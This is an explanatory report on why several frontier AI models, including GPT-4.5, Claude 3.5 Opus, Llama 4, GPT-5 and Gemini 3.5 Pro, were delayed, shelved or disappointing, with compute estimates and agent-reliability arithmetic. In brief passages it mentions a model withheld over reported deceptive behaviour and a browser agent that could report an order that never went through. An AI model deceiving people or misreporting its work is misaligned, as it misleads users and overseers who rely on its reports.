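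OpenAI had warned that it might withdraw the GPT-4.5 preview, so it broke no promise by doing so. But it is hard to believe that the company spent two years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a model intending to sell it to developers for four and a half months. Nobody has disclosed an internal revenue target, but if there was one, GPT-4.5 very probably missed it.

### "Ten times smarter"

In the April 2025 video, the team said its goal was to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Deciphr AI's summary of the conversation includes this aim, and Timewell, also a secondary source, adds that the team ultimately met it. The longest word-for-word excerpts are in notes by Lockwood, a sceptical commentator, which contain transcription errors such as "test laws" for "test loss".

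Smartness has no unit, so the target makes sense only if the team measured it in something else. Judging by the excerpts, that seems to have been computing power. One engineer talked about "aiming for another 10x jump" while explaining why OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters. Another speaker said that OpenAI treats each whole number in a GPT model's name as a hundredfold increase. Half a number is then a tenfold increase, because two tenfold steps make a hundredfold one. The name GPT-4.5 therefore suggests that the model reached ten times GPT-4's compute, although Lockwood concludes from the same convention that it fell short.

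Chen gave Kantrowitz the same explanation of the name, except that he counted improvements in efficiency as well as raw computing power towards the order of magnitude. Either way, a developer can reach a target like this by finishing the training run as planned, regardless of how useful the model turns out to be.

The team also forecast test loss. One speaker said a defining feature of GPT models is that "you can predict the test loss". He added that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down, and attributed GPT-4.5's common sense and grasp of nuance to a small improvement in loss. OpenAI's best material for measuring test loss was its own internal code, which the model could not have memorised because the code had never been on the internet.

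When Kantrowitz asked whether the returns from scaling were starting to tail off, Chen answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models, and that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Chen was promoting a product that day and gave no figures, but he had seen the data and publicly made a claim that OpenAI's own records could later contradict. The test-loss series that OpenAI later published gives him some support, since Mowshowitz reads it as showing little change for years, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The series shows that the loss fell, but not whether it fell exactly as far as OpenAI had projected.

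The naming convention also weakens the most damaging report from 2024, because it implies that GPT-4 had about a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, while Orion had only about ten times that of GPT-4. If the exponent in the loss formula is −0.05 (again an invented figure), a hundredfold increase in compute removes about 21 percent of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase about 11 percent. Orion's gain should therefore have been smaller than GPT-4's even if everything had gone to plan. A fairer comparison is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Karpathy remembered as less dramatic than people now assume. He had taken part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5, and the participants struggled to come up with good examples. Testing GPT-4.5 felt the same to him, with everything "a little bit better".

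This does not refute the former employees' claim that OpenAI wanted Orion to be GPT-5. Epoch AI also considers the claim likely in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI may have counted on better methods to supply the remaining factor of ten, or it may have applied the convention strictly only once it needed a name. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that executives would decide largely on gut feeling whether the model was smart enough to be GPT-5. If so, Chen's rule is at best a partial explanation, and OpenAI might have called a better Orion GPT-5 even with the same compute.

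Training was difficult, which may explain some of the pessimism in the leaks. Early in the run, hardware failed often and the estimated time to finish was about two years, but the estimate fell after engineers fixed several problems. Many seemingly unrelated symptoms came from one bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software OpenAI used to build the model. The team had thought this the least likely cause. A speaker recalled that about half the times the team worried about the run, it looked "really bad" and then turned out to be fine. Somebody who left the company or talked to a reporter during one of those periods could have honestly described a problem that the team later solved.

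### Checking the trend from outside

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's projections, but they can estimate how well a model with GPT-4.5's compute should do on public benchmarks. tmychow's post does this in three steps.

The first is to estimate how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it has never disclosed. A common rule of thumb for training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token.
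- D is the number of tokens in the training.
- The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter and token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

Unofficial reports put GPT-4 at 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³), or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two other routes lead to similar figures. One starts from reports that OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for three months at 33 percent of their maximum speed:

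25,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.33 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other estimate multiplies GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP by 100, the usual increase from one whole-number GPT version to the next, which gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The post's final estimate for GPT-4 is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying that by ten gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5.

The second step is to find out what extra compute usually buys. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Its methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the models' scores should come mostly from compute. In its simplest form, a trend through their scores looks like this:

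expected score = α + β × log₁₀(C)

Here α sets the height of the line, and β is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds.

In the last step, tmychow calculated the expected score for 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and compared it with GPT-4.5's actual score. As an invented example, if the line gives 60 percent at GPT-4's compute and β is 12, a model with ten times as much compute should score 72 percent. A score of 65 would mean the added pretraining compute helped less than the trend predicts, and a score of 75 would mean it helped more. GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend on the benchmarks in the post.

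The three estimates of GPT-4's compute differ by a factor of 1.5 at most, which is less than a fifth of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. With the invented β of 12, that difference would shift the expected score by only about two points. The factor of ten is a bigger concern, because if Chen's order of magnitude included better efficiency, OpenAI used less than ten times the raw compute, and the model did even better for its size than the test suggests.

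Extending the Llama line is riskier. By the same rule of thumb, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters would have needed about 100 trillion tokens to use as much compute as GPT-4.5. That is roughly eight times the number of tokens GPT-4 reportedly had, so the line has to continue well past its last point. A straight line will also eventually predict benchmark scores above 100 percent, which no model can reach. And because the trend describes Meta's models, GPT-4.5 could land on it and still have disappointed by OpenAI's own standards if OpenAI had better data or methods than Meta.

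A reader pointed out a further problem in a comment under the article. Post-training had become more effective between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks that companies report, so a high final score could hide weak pretraining. Only someone with access to the models before post-training could separate the two effects. The article tries to account for better methods by assuming that efficiency improves fourfold a year, or 16-fold over two years. Combined with ten times the raw compute, this gives a 160-fold increase in "effective compute" since GPT-4. Measuring the expected gain from GPT-4's own score in this way gave very similar results, which is reassuring, but the fourfold rate is only an assumption.

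The test is decent evidence against the claim that scaling had stopped working, and a serious problem for Marcus's reading. He inferred a failure of scaling laws from a product's name, but the available scores show roughly the expected gain. The test doesn't show that OpenAI was satisfied, because a model can be on trend and still be worth less than it cost, or less than its makers had told investors to expect. Slashdot's excerpts from the Wall Street Journal tie OpenAI's $157 billion valuation largely to Altman's prediction that GPT-5 would be a "significant leap forward", and Marcus has a stronger case when he measures OpenAI's progress against that prediction.

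### Why an on-trend model disappointed people

tmychow attributes the public reaction mainly to the number of models released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 within months, and people could compare the two directly. By the time GPT-4.5 arrived, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, and each had made further progress less surprising. Some 2024 models matched or beat GPT-4 at an estimated quarter to an eighth of its size. These releases explain much of the public reaction, but not why researchers inside OpenAI were reportedly disappointed when they compared Orion with GPT-4 itself.

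Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training methods that appeared around September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a company could spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on ordinary post-training, or get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reasoning post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough figure that depends on the benchmark, but even a factor of three would have made GPT-4.5 look like poor value. OpenAI went on to train GPT-5 with less compute. On this account, OpenAI predicted GPT-4.5's performance fairly well but didn't foresee how soon its own researchers would find a cheaper method.

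OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Its launch post presented models like GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for future reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks that doing so would have taken too much time or too many experiments while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. If that is right, the expectation that GPT-4.5 would serve as a base for better systems also went largely unmet, at least in the GPT-5 generation.

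A shortage of data is the only cause that both the anonymous sources and the named team mention. In the video, a team member said that OpenAI had mainly lacked computing power up to GPT-4, but that GPT-4.5 was "much more data bound" in some respects. OpenAI hired programmers and mathematicians to write new material and explain their reasoning. The Wall Street Journal calculated that a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, a rate at which matching GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens would take thousands of years. Newly written text can fill particular gaps but can't replace the internet as a source of training data. The shortage probably limited the model, but not enough to push its benchmark scores below the Llama trend.

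The gap that mattered most to customers was in programming, where Bloomberg's sources had said that data was scarce. OpenAI's usual defence was that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. That applies to its loss to o3-mini, but not to its losses to other models that answered without reasoning first. On Paul Gauthier's independent programming benchmark, GPT-4.5 scored 45 percent, almost double GPT-4o's 23.1 percent. But the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 48 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 percent with its reasoning switched off.

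## Which other flagship models were delayed, shelved or poorly received?

The Bloomberg article that described OpenAI's struggles with Orion in late 2024 also reported trouble with Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. Since then, Meta has shelved its largest model, OpenAI has mishandled the launch of a good one, and Google has missed a release month that its chief executive announced at a conference. As with GPT-4.5, smaller and cheaper models, often from the same company, could do most of what several of these flagships did.

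### Google's Gemini 2.0

Three people with knowledge of the project told Bloomberg that the upcoming version of Gemini was not meeting Google's internal expectations. The Verge had reported in October 2024 that Google wanted to release Gemini 2.0 in December, and that the model's gains were smaller than the team at its DeepMind lab had hoped. Neither report gave a target score that the model had missed. Google replied that it was pleased with Gemini's progress.

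Google kept the December date, but with a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The larger Gemini 2.0 Pro followed in February 2025 as an experimental version, and Google replaced it before giving it a full release. The replacement, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning model released on 25 March. It went straight to first place on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Google credited a better base model and better post-training. The leaks were probably right about the model Google had in November, but Google released a better one within five months.

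### Claude 3.5 Opus, the model Anthropic never sold

In 2024, Anthropic sold its models in three sizes: Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, it said that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. It released 3.5 Haiku that autumn, together with an improved Sonnet, but did not release 3.5 Opus and removed the mention of it from its website.

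According to Bloomberg, Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. Anthropic called the change to its website a marketing decision. Amodei said on a podcast that November that Anthropic still planned to release the model, but he gave no date.

In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a rival account, saying that 3.5 Opus had turned out well and had improved as much as expected for its scale, but that Anthropic was using it internally to improve Sonnet. A large model can write answers to many questions, the best of which the developer uses to train a smaller model. It can also grade the smaller model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Either way, the developer pays to run the large model during training, while customers run only the smaller one.

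Amodei contradicted at least part of this in January 2025. In an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, he wrote that, contrary to rumours, no larger or more expensive model had helped train 3.5 Sonnet. He also wrote that Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the June version. His denial may therefore not cover the improved October version, which a finished Opus could most plausibly have helped train. Neither side published measurements, so outsiders can't tell whether Opus performed worse than predicted.

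The two accounts agree that Opus was hard to sell, and Anthropic's prices show why. The previous Opus cost five times as much per token as 3.5 Sonnet, which was already better than it on most tests. A buyer who can check the results cares about the cost of each solved task:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In an invented example, Sonnet solves half of a company's tasks at $1 per attempt, so each solved task costs $2. Opus, at $5 per attempt, would cost $5 per solved task even if it never failed. The large model is worth its price only for tasks that the small one can't do at all, or where a mistake is expensive.

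Anthropic's next Opus was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It scored 72.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day at a fifth of the price, scored 72.7 percent. Anthropic recommended Opus for long, difficult jobs, which the test hardly covers. In November 2025 it cut the price of Opus by two thirds with Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus broke a public, dated promise to release Claude 3.5 Opus, and the model may also have been less capable than Anthropic expected.

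### Llama 4 and its leaderboard entry

Meta's case is less ambiguous. On Saturday 5 April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion.

Meta's launch post put Maverick near the top of LMArena with a score of 1417, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns many such votes into a score for each model. The scores use the Elo system from chess. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the expected share of votes for A is

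P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of the votes.

The entry was an experimental version, different from the model that people could download. Meta described it in a note in its post as "optimized for conversationality". In about 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, this version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that Meta's reading of the site's rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers. The public Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

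Meta had also chosen its entry from many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the company had privately tested 27 on the site before the launch. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If chance moved each score by about 10 points (a figure chosen for illustration), the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would look about 20 points better than it was, which would raise its share of votes against an equal rival only from 50 to about 53 percent. Luck can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so the tuning for conversation must have caused most of it. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could test variants.

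The public Maverick also disappointed programmers, scoring about 16 percent on Paul Gauthier's coding benchmark, where GPT-4.5 had scored 45 percent a few weeks earlier. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a rumour that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed uneven quality on the companies hosting the models, which he said needed a few days to get their software right. That can explain differences between hosts, but hardly a gap this large months later, and Maverick's reputation never recovered.

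LeCun, who had left Meta by then, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset and lost confidence in the people involved. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team and had fallen out with Meta over its direction, so he wasn't neutral. But Meta's next steps fit his account. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new laboratory.

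### What became of Behemoth

Behemoth was meant to be the flagship of the family. Meta said it used 288 billion of its nearly two trillion parameters per token, and that an unfinished version beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta also said it had used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, much as SemiAnalysis believed Anthropic had used Opus.

With Meta's figure of more than 30 trillion training tokens, the rule of thumb for training compute gives at least

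6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, which would require some 35 trillion tokens. Most leading models of the time used less than three times GPT-4's compute, yet Epoch AI says Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had first planned to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and had put it off until autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some doubted it was sufficiently better than earlier ones to justify a release. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results, and that work on it stopped once the new laboratory opened. Meta never released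 it.

SemiAnalysis offered a technical explanation that month, pointing to the chunked attention that Behemoth's designers had used to save memory. A model normally uses all the earlier tokens to predict each new one. With chunked attention, most layers divide the text into blocks and use only the earlier tokens in the current block. At the start of a block, these layers can't use the text immediately before it, even though a long chain of reasoning can run across several blocks. Some layers still covered the whole text, but according to SemiAnalysis they couldn't make up for the loss.

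The firm also said that, partway through the run, Meta changed its rule for assigning tokens to experts and its source of web text, and that it had trouble cleaning and deduplicating the text. If this is right, small trial runs did not reveal the design's problems, although developers usually rely on such trials to catch choices that fail at scale. SemiAnalysis did not name its sources, and Meta has not published a post-mortem, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

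Meta's next flagship was also briefly delayed. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that the company had postponed a model code-named Avocado from March to at least May because it did worse than rivals' models in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. In April Meta released Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, but did not release its weights. Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that an update, Muse Spark 1.3, had passed every Google model on a well-known capability index by September.

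### GPT-5's bad first week

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had raised expectations for weeks. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had instantly answered a question he couldn't, which made him feel useless next to the AI. The day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD.

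In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a quick model for ordinary questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the difficulty of the message, the tools it needed and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models. But the router failed for part of the first day, so hard questions could go to the quick model. Altman wrote that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Even when the router worked, users couldn't easily tell which model had answered them, so two people discussing GPT-5 could be describing different models.

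OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without notice. Many users protested at losing GPT-4o. They liked its warm style, and some treated it as a companion. OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. The company also had to correct charts in its launch presentation because the heights of some bars did not match their numbers.

Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about GPT-4o's particular qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. A week after the launch he told reporters, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." He was admitting mistakes in how OpenAI introduced GPT-5, but did not say that the model's abilities had fallen short. In February 2026 OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds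 of millions of users, that is still a large number of people, but far fewer than the anger in August suggested.

The effort to get more people to use reasoning succeeded. Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen within days from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and among Plus subscribers from 7 percent to 24 percent.

### Was GPT-5 a small step?

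Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments, may well have used more compute than GPT-4.5's. Before reasoning models appeared, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could greatly increase post-training while adding little to the total. Epoch AI expected this opportunity to be brief and predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5.

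Less compute does not necessarily mean a smaller improvement. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's over GPT-3, and found dramatic gains both times. Few benchmarks cover all three models, because by 2025 systems scored close to 100 percent on most tests that GPT-3 could do at all. The best common measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

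The second figure is smaller, but the wait was also shorter. The time that the horizon took to double is

doubling time = months between releases ÷ log₂(growth factor)

- From GPT-3 (June 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023): 33 ÷ log₂(36) = 33 ÷ 5.2, or about 6.4 months.
- From GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025): 29 ÷ log₂(25) = 29 ÷ 4.6, or about 6.2 months.

On this measure, progress was as fast in the second period as in the first.

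Epoch AI calls its comparison naive, with good reason. It chose benchmarks that were popular in each period and on which the earlier model did badly, which makes a large gain more likely in both periods. It counted raw percentage points, although going from 90 to 95 percent may be harder than going from 50 to 55. On three tests it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used scores from later versions instead, so it probably understated GPT-5's gain there. The 25-fold increase in time horizon was also measured mostly on software tasks, where OpenAI had concentrated its efforts, so someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters had no reason to notice it.

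As with GPT-4.5, earlier releases had made GPT-5 less surprising. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes, only one and a half times as long. Free users, who had mostly been using GPT-4o, got a larger improvement, but they reached GPT-5 through a router that was broken on launch day.

On the available evidence, the public was therefore more disappointed than OpenAI. Altman had invited the disappointment by comparing the model to an expert with a PhD. Any user could test that claim with a simple question, and the model failed enough of them on the first day that examples spread widely on social media. The one hint that OpenAI had hoped for more is a report in The Information, a week before the launch, that the improvement would be smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI notes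 that many people outside the company had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. By that standard it was 21 months late, though its capabilities were on trend when it was released.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June 2026

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The newsletter writer Dias (2026) recalls in *Nothing is on Fire at Google* that it scored four points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at less than half the running cost. On 19 May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small, fast model. Google wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that the larger 3.5 Pro was "already being used internally" and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also gave June as the release month at the company's developer conference.

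Pichai's forecast of a June release was unusually clear-cut because it came from the top of the company, covered a model that already existed, and fell due within six weeks, but Google still missed it. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve it, particularly at programming. The model was only about two weeks past the public deadline, so a delay of months suggests an earlier internal target, which Google had presumably missed before Pichai announced the June date.

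Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former Google employees, who described frustration that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing better models. In late June, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was due out, Google changed the model's training data to improve its programming. The results fell short of expectations, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). Only one of the ten employees provided this detail, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

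Google did not dispute the delay. A spokesperson said the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, was in productive contact with the US government, and was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models". The government may have caused the delay, since it had held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer and had forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models for some weeks. But Google never said so, and if the model had been finished and the government was holding it up, Google would have had good reason to say it.

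Pichai had admitted in May that Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job on its own. He linked this to Google's lack of a popular coding product like those that supplied its competitors with data. The developer of such a product can see what programmers ask for, which changes they keep and where the agent gets stuck. It can turn these records into training tasks, which improve the model and attract more programmers. Google could not simply buy this data or collect it from the web, which may be why a change of data in June helped so little.

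李 reports in *Gemini 3.5 Pro延迟发布、人才持续流失* that Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, believed Google had missed the first use of AI that businesses clearly wanted to pay for because it had put its resources into search and into image and video models. Google replied that coding is one of several fields on the route to human-level AI. It had already set up a special team to catch up, with co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. By April, Brin was telling staff to turn the company's models into "primary developers" of code.

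Computing power was also short. Reuters reported in August that tight capacity and disputes between managers had left coding without enough resources. Dias argues that Google preferred to rent out its chips, since Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips over five years, and cloud revenue grew 82 percent in the second quarter. He concedes that he doesn't know how Google divided its chips. The timing fits his argument, but strong cloud revenue doesn't rule out a bad training run as a cause of the delay.

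Six current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delay, according to ETtoday's *Gemini 3.5 Pro為何遲遲未登場* (2026). Google denied this and said that fewer AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Morale is the weakest of these explanations, because low morale can as easily result from falling behind competitors as cause it.

### Overtaken by its own small model

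Google kept improving Flash while it worked on Pro, releasing four Flash models between May and early September. Shao reports that the last of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in about 74 percent of attempts on a test of changes to existing software, at an average cost of $2.36 for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus. People at Google told the Wall Street Journal that Flash takes less computing power to modify than Pro, so several teams could test changes at the same time.

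The Journal also reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash. Claude 3.5 Opus had faced the same problem, but Google also kept improving its smaller model during the delay, so a Pro that would have been worth selling in June might no longer be worth selling by August.

Flash did not keep Google at the frontier. In August SemiAnalysis ranked Google eighth among AI laboratories by the Artificial Analysis index. SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and would promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). A month earlier, one user had spotted 3.5 Pro on the Arena leaderboard and run one test before the model disappeared after half an hour. By September Google's best model on the index, 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth.

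Google appears to have skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro. The changelog for its developer service still had no entry for the model on 22 September, and the company announced Gemini 4 Argon as its flagship on 30 September. Pichai had prepared investors for the change in July, when he described work on Gemini 4 and Google's "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind by the time Argon was on general sale.

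### Doubts about Gemini 4

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's new model on 30 September as one for real-world programming, office work and defence against cyberattacks. At first, only Google's staff and selected cybersecurity partners could use it. The same day, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had used Argon thought it did well on benchmarks but disappointed in practice. They said it struggled with some programming tasks, especially web page design, and was so large that it might be expensive to run. According to *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026), two of them saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores in ways that make it less useful.

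Google called the claim that Argon underperformed at coding "inaccurate". Opinion inside the company varied, according to the summary in The Star's *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026), and some employees thought that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were improving faster than Gemini. That complaint is about Google's position relative to its competitors, so employees could have made it even if Argon had met all its internal targets.

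On 13 October Google put Argon on general sale. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that it ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures performance in finance, coding, law and tax work. The index is itself a set of benchmarks, so the ranking doesn't rebut the charge of benchmaxxing. Google's internal figures are more relevant. Engineers who used Argon in Google's coding tool submitted over 35 percent more code written with agents, and had to undo changes nearly a third less often. The Chrome team reorganised old code in weeks, having expected the work to take months.

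The figures for submitted and undone code are ambiguous. If the number of undone changes fell by a third while submissions rose by 35 percent, the share of changes that engineers undid roughly halved (0.67 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.5). If Google meant that the share itself fell by a third, the improvement was smaller. Both readings suggest that the model is useful for programming, but neither is much evidence about web page design, where employees had found it weakest, and Google picked the examples.

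Google did not repeat OpenAI's mistake of pricing a flagship out of ordinary use. Argon started at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Google said both prices would double after 30 November. Even the doubled input price is about a nineteenth of what OpenAI had charged for GPT-4.5. But it is also more than five times the introductory price of 3.8 Flash, so customers again had to decide how much the larger model was worth to them. Argon's low price doesn't prove that it is cheap to run, because Google can afford to sell below cost to win customers back.

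Gemini 3.5 Pro fell short of Google's expectations, missing a public date and, by all accounts, internal goals in programming. The evidence that Gemini 4 fell short is much weaker. It comes from unnamed employees who spoke before the general release, and Google denied the main complaint.

### Late models at xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announces release dates more freely than any other leader in the field. He promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024 and released it in February 2025. That April he said subscribers would get Grok 3.5 the following week, but it never came out, and xAI went on to release Grok 4 in July. He then expected Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but in November he pushed it back to the first quarter of 2026. When SemiAnalysis compared Gemini with its rivals in August 2026, the xAI model ahead of it was still Grok 4.5, IT之家 reports. Because Musk gives dates so freely,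 a missed date is weaker evidence of a technical setback at xAI than Google's single missed month is of one at Google.

DeepSeek made no public promises, so its shortfalls are known only from press reports. Its reasoning model R1 became famous in January 2025, and Reuters reported that the company planned to release a successor, R2, in May. The Information later reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported another cause of the delay. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but after persistent technical failures the company went back to Nvidia's for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. DeepSeek released other models, but no R2, before its next full generation, V4, appeared in April 2026.

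### The causes compared

Most of these models had more than one problem, so some appear more than once in the table. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but the table leaves it out because it reportedly failed safety standards, not capability goals (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

| Cause | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gemini 3.5 Pro, Behemoth | One unnamed source for Gemini; SemiAnalysis for Behemoth |
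| Training method | Behemoth, DeepSeek's R2 | SemiAnalysis for Behemoth; press reports on the Huawei chips for R2 |
| Coding skill | Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.5 Pro, perhaps Gemini 4 | A public benchmark for Maverick; employees for both Geminis, with a denial from Google for Gemini 4 |
| Cost compared with a smaller model | Claude 3.5 Opus, Gemini 3.5 Pro | Press reports, supported by the companies' own prices |
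| Launch errors | GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick | Altman's admissions for GPT-5; LMArena's statement for Maverick |

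## Why did the first general-purpose agent products underdeliver?

The first general-purpose agents came out on schedule, unlike many of the disappointing flagship models, which were late or never released. They had respectable test scores, but few people kept using them. The agents made too many mistakes on long jobs to save much time, and many subscribers didn't know what to ask them to do. By late 2026 agents had become far more capable, and Meta's Muse had millions of weekly users.

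### How an agent uses a computer

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains how the company's first browser agent, Operator, worked. Its model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning skills from reinforcement learning. Operator used the same buttons, menus and text boxes as a person, so websites didn't have to provide a special connection for it. It repeated a loop:

1. The software took a screenshot and added it to the model's input.
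2. The model wrote out its reasoning about what to do next, using the current screenshot and the earlier ones.
3. The model chose an action, such as a click or some typing, and the software carried it out with a virtual mouse and keyboard.

The next screenshot showed the result, so the model could try again if a click had missed. The loop ended when the model judged that it had finished, or when it needed the user to enter a password or solve a CAPTCHA. The model could be wrong about having finished, and so stop too early or report an order that had never gone through.

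### How small errors add up

Errors build up over a long task as they did over a long Galactica article. If each step succeeds with probability r, all n steps succeed with probability rⁿ:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that is 98 percent reliable per step looks good in a ten-step demonstration but fails almost two thirds of 50-step jobs. To finish 95 percent of those jobs, it needs to be 99.9 percent reliable per step, which means making a twentieth as many errors.

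The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error and that errors are independent of each other. Neither is quite true. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share q of its errors. Its effective reliability per step is then

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

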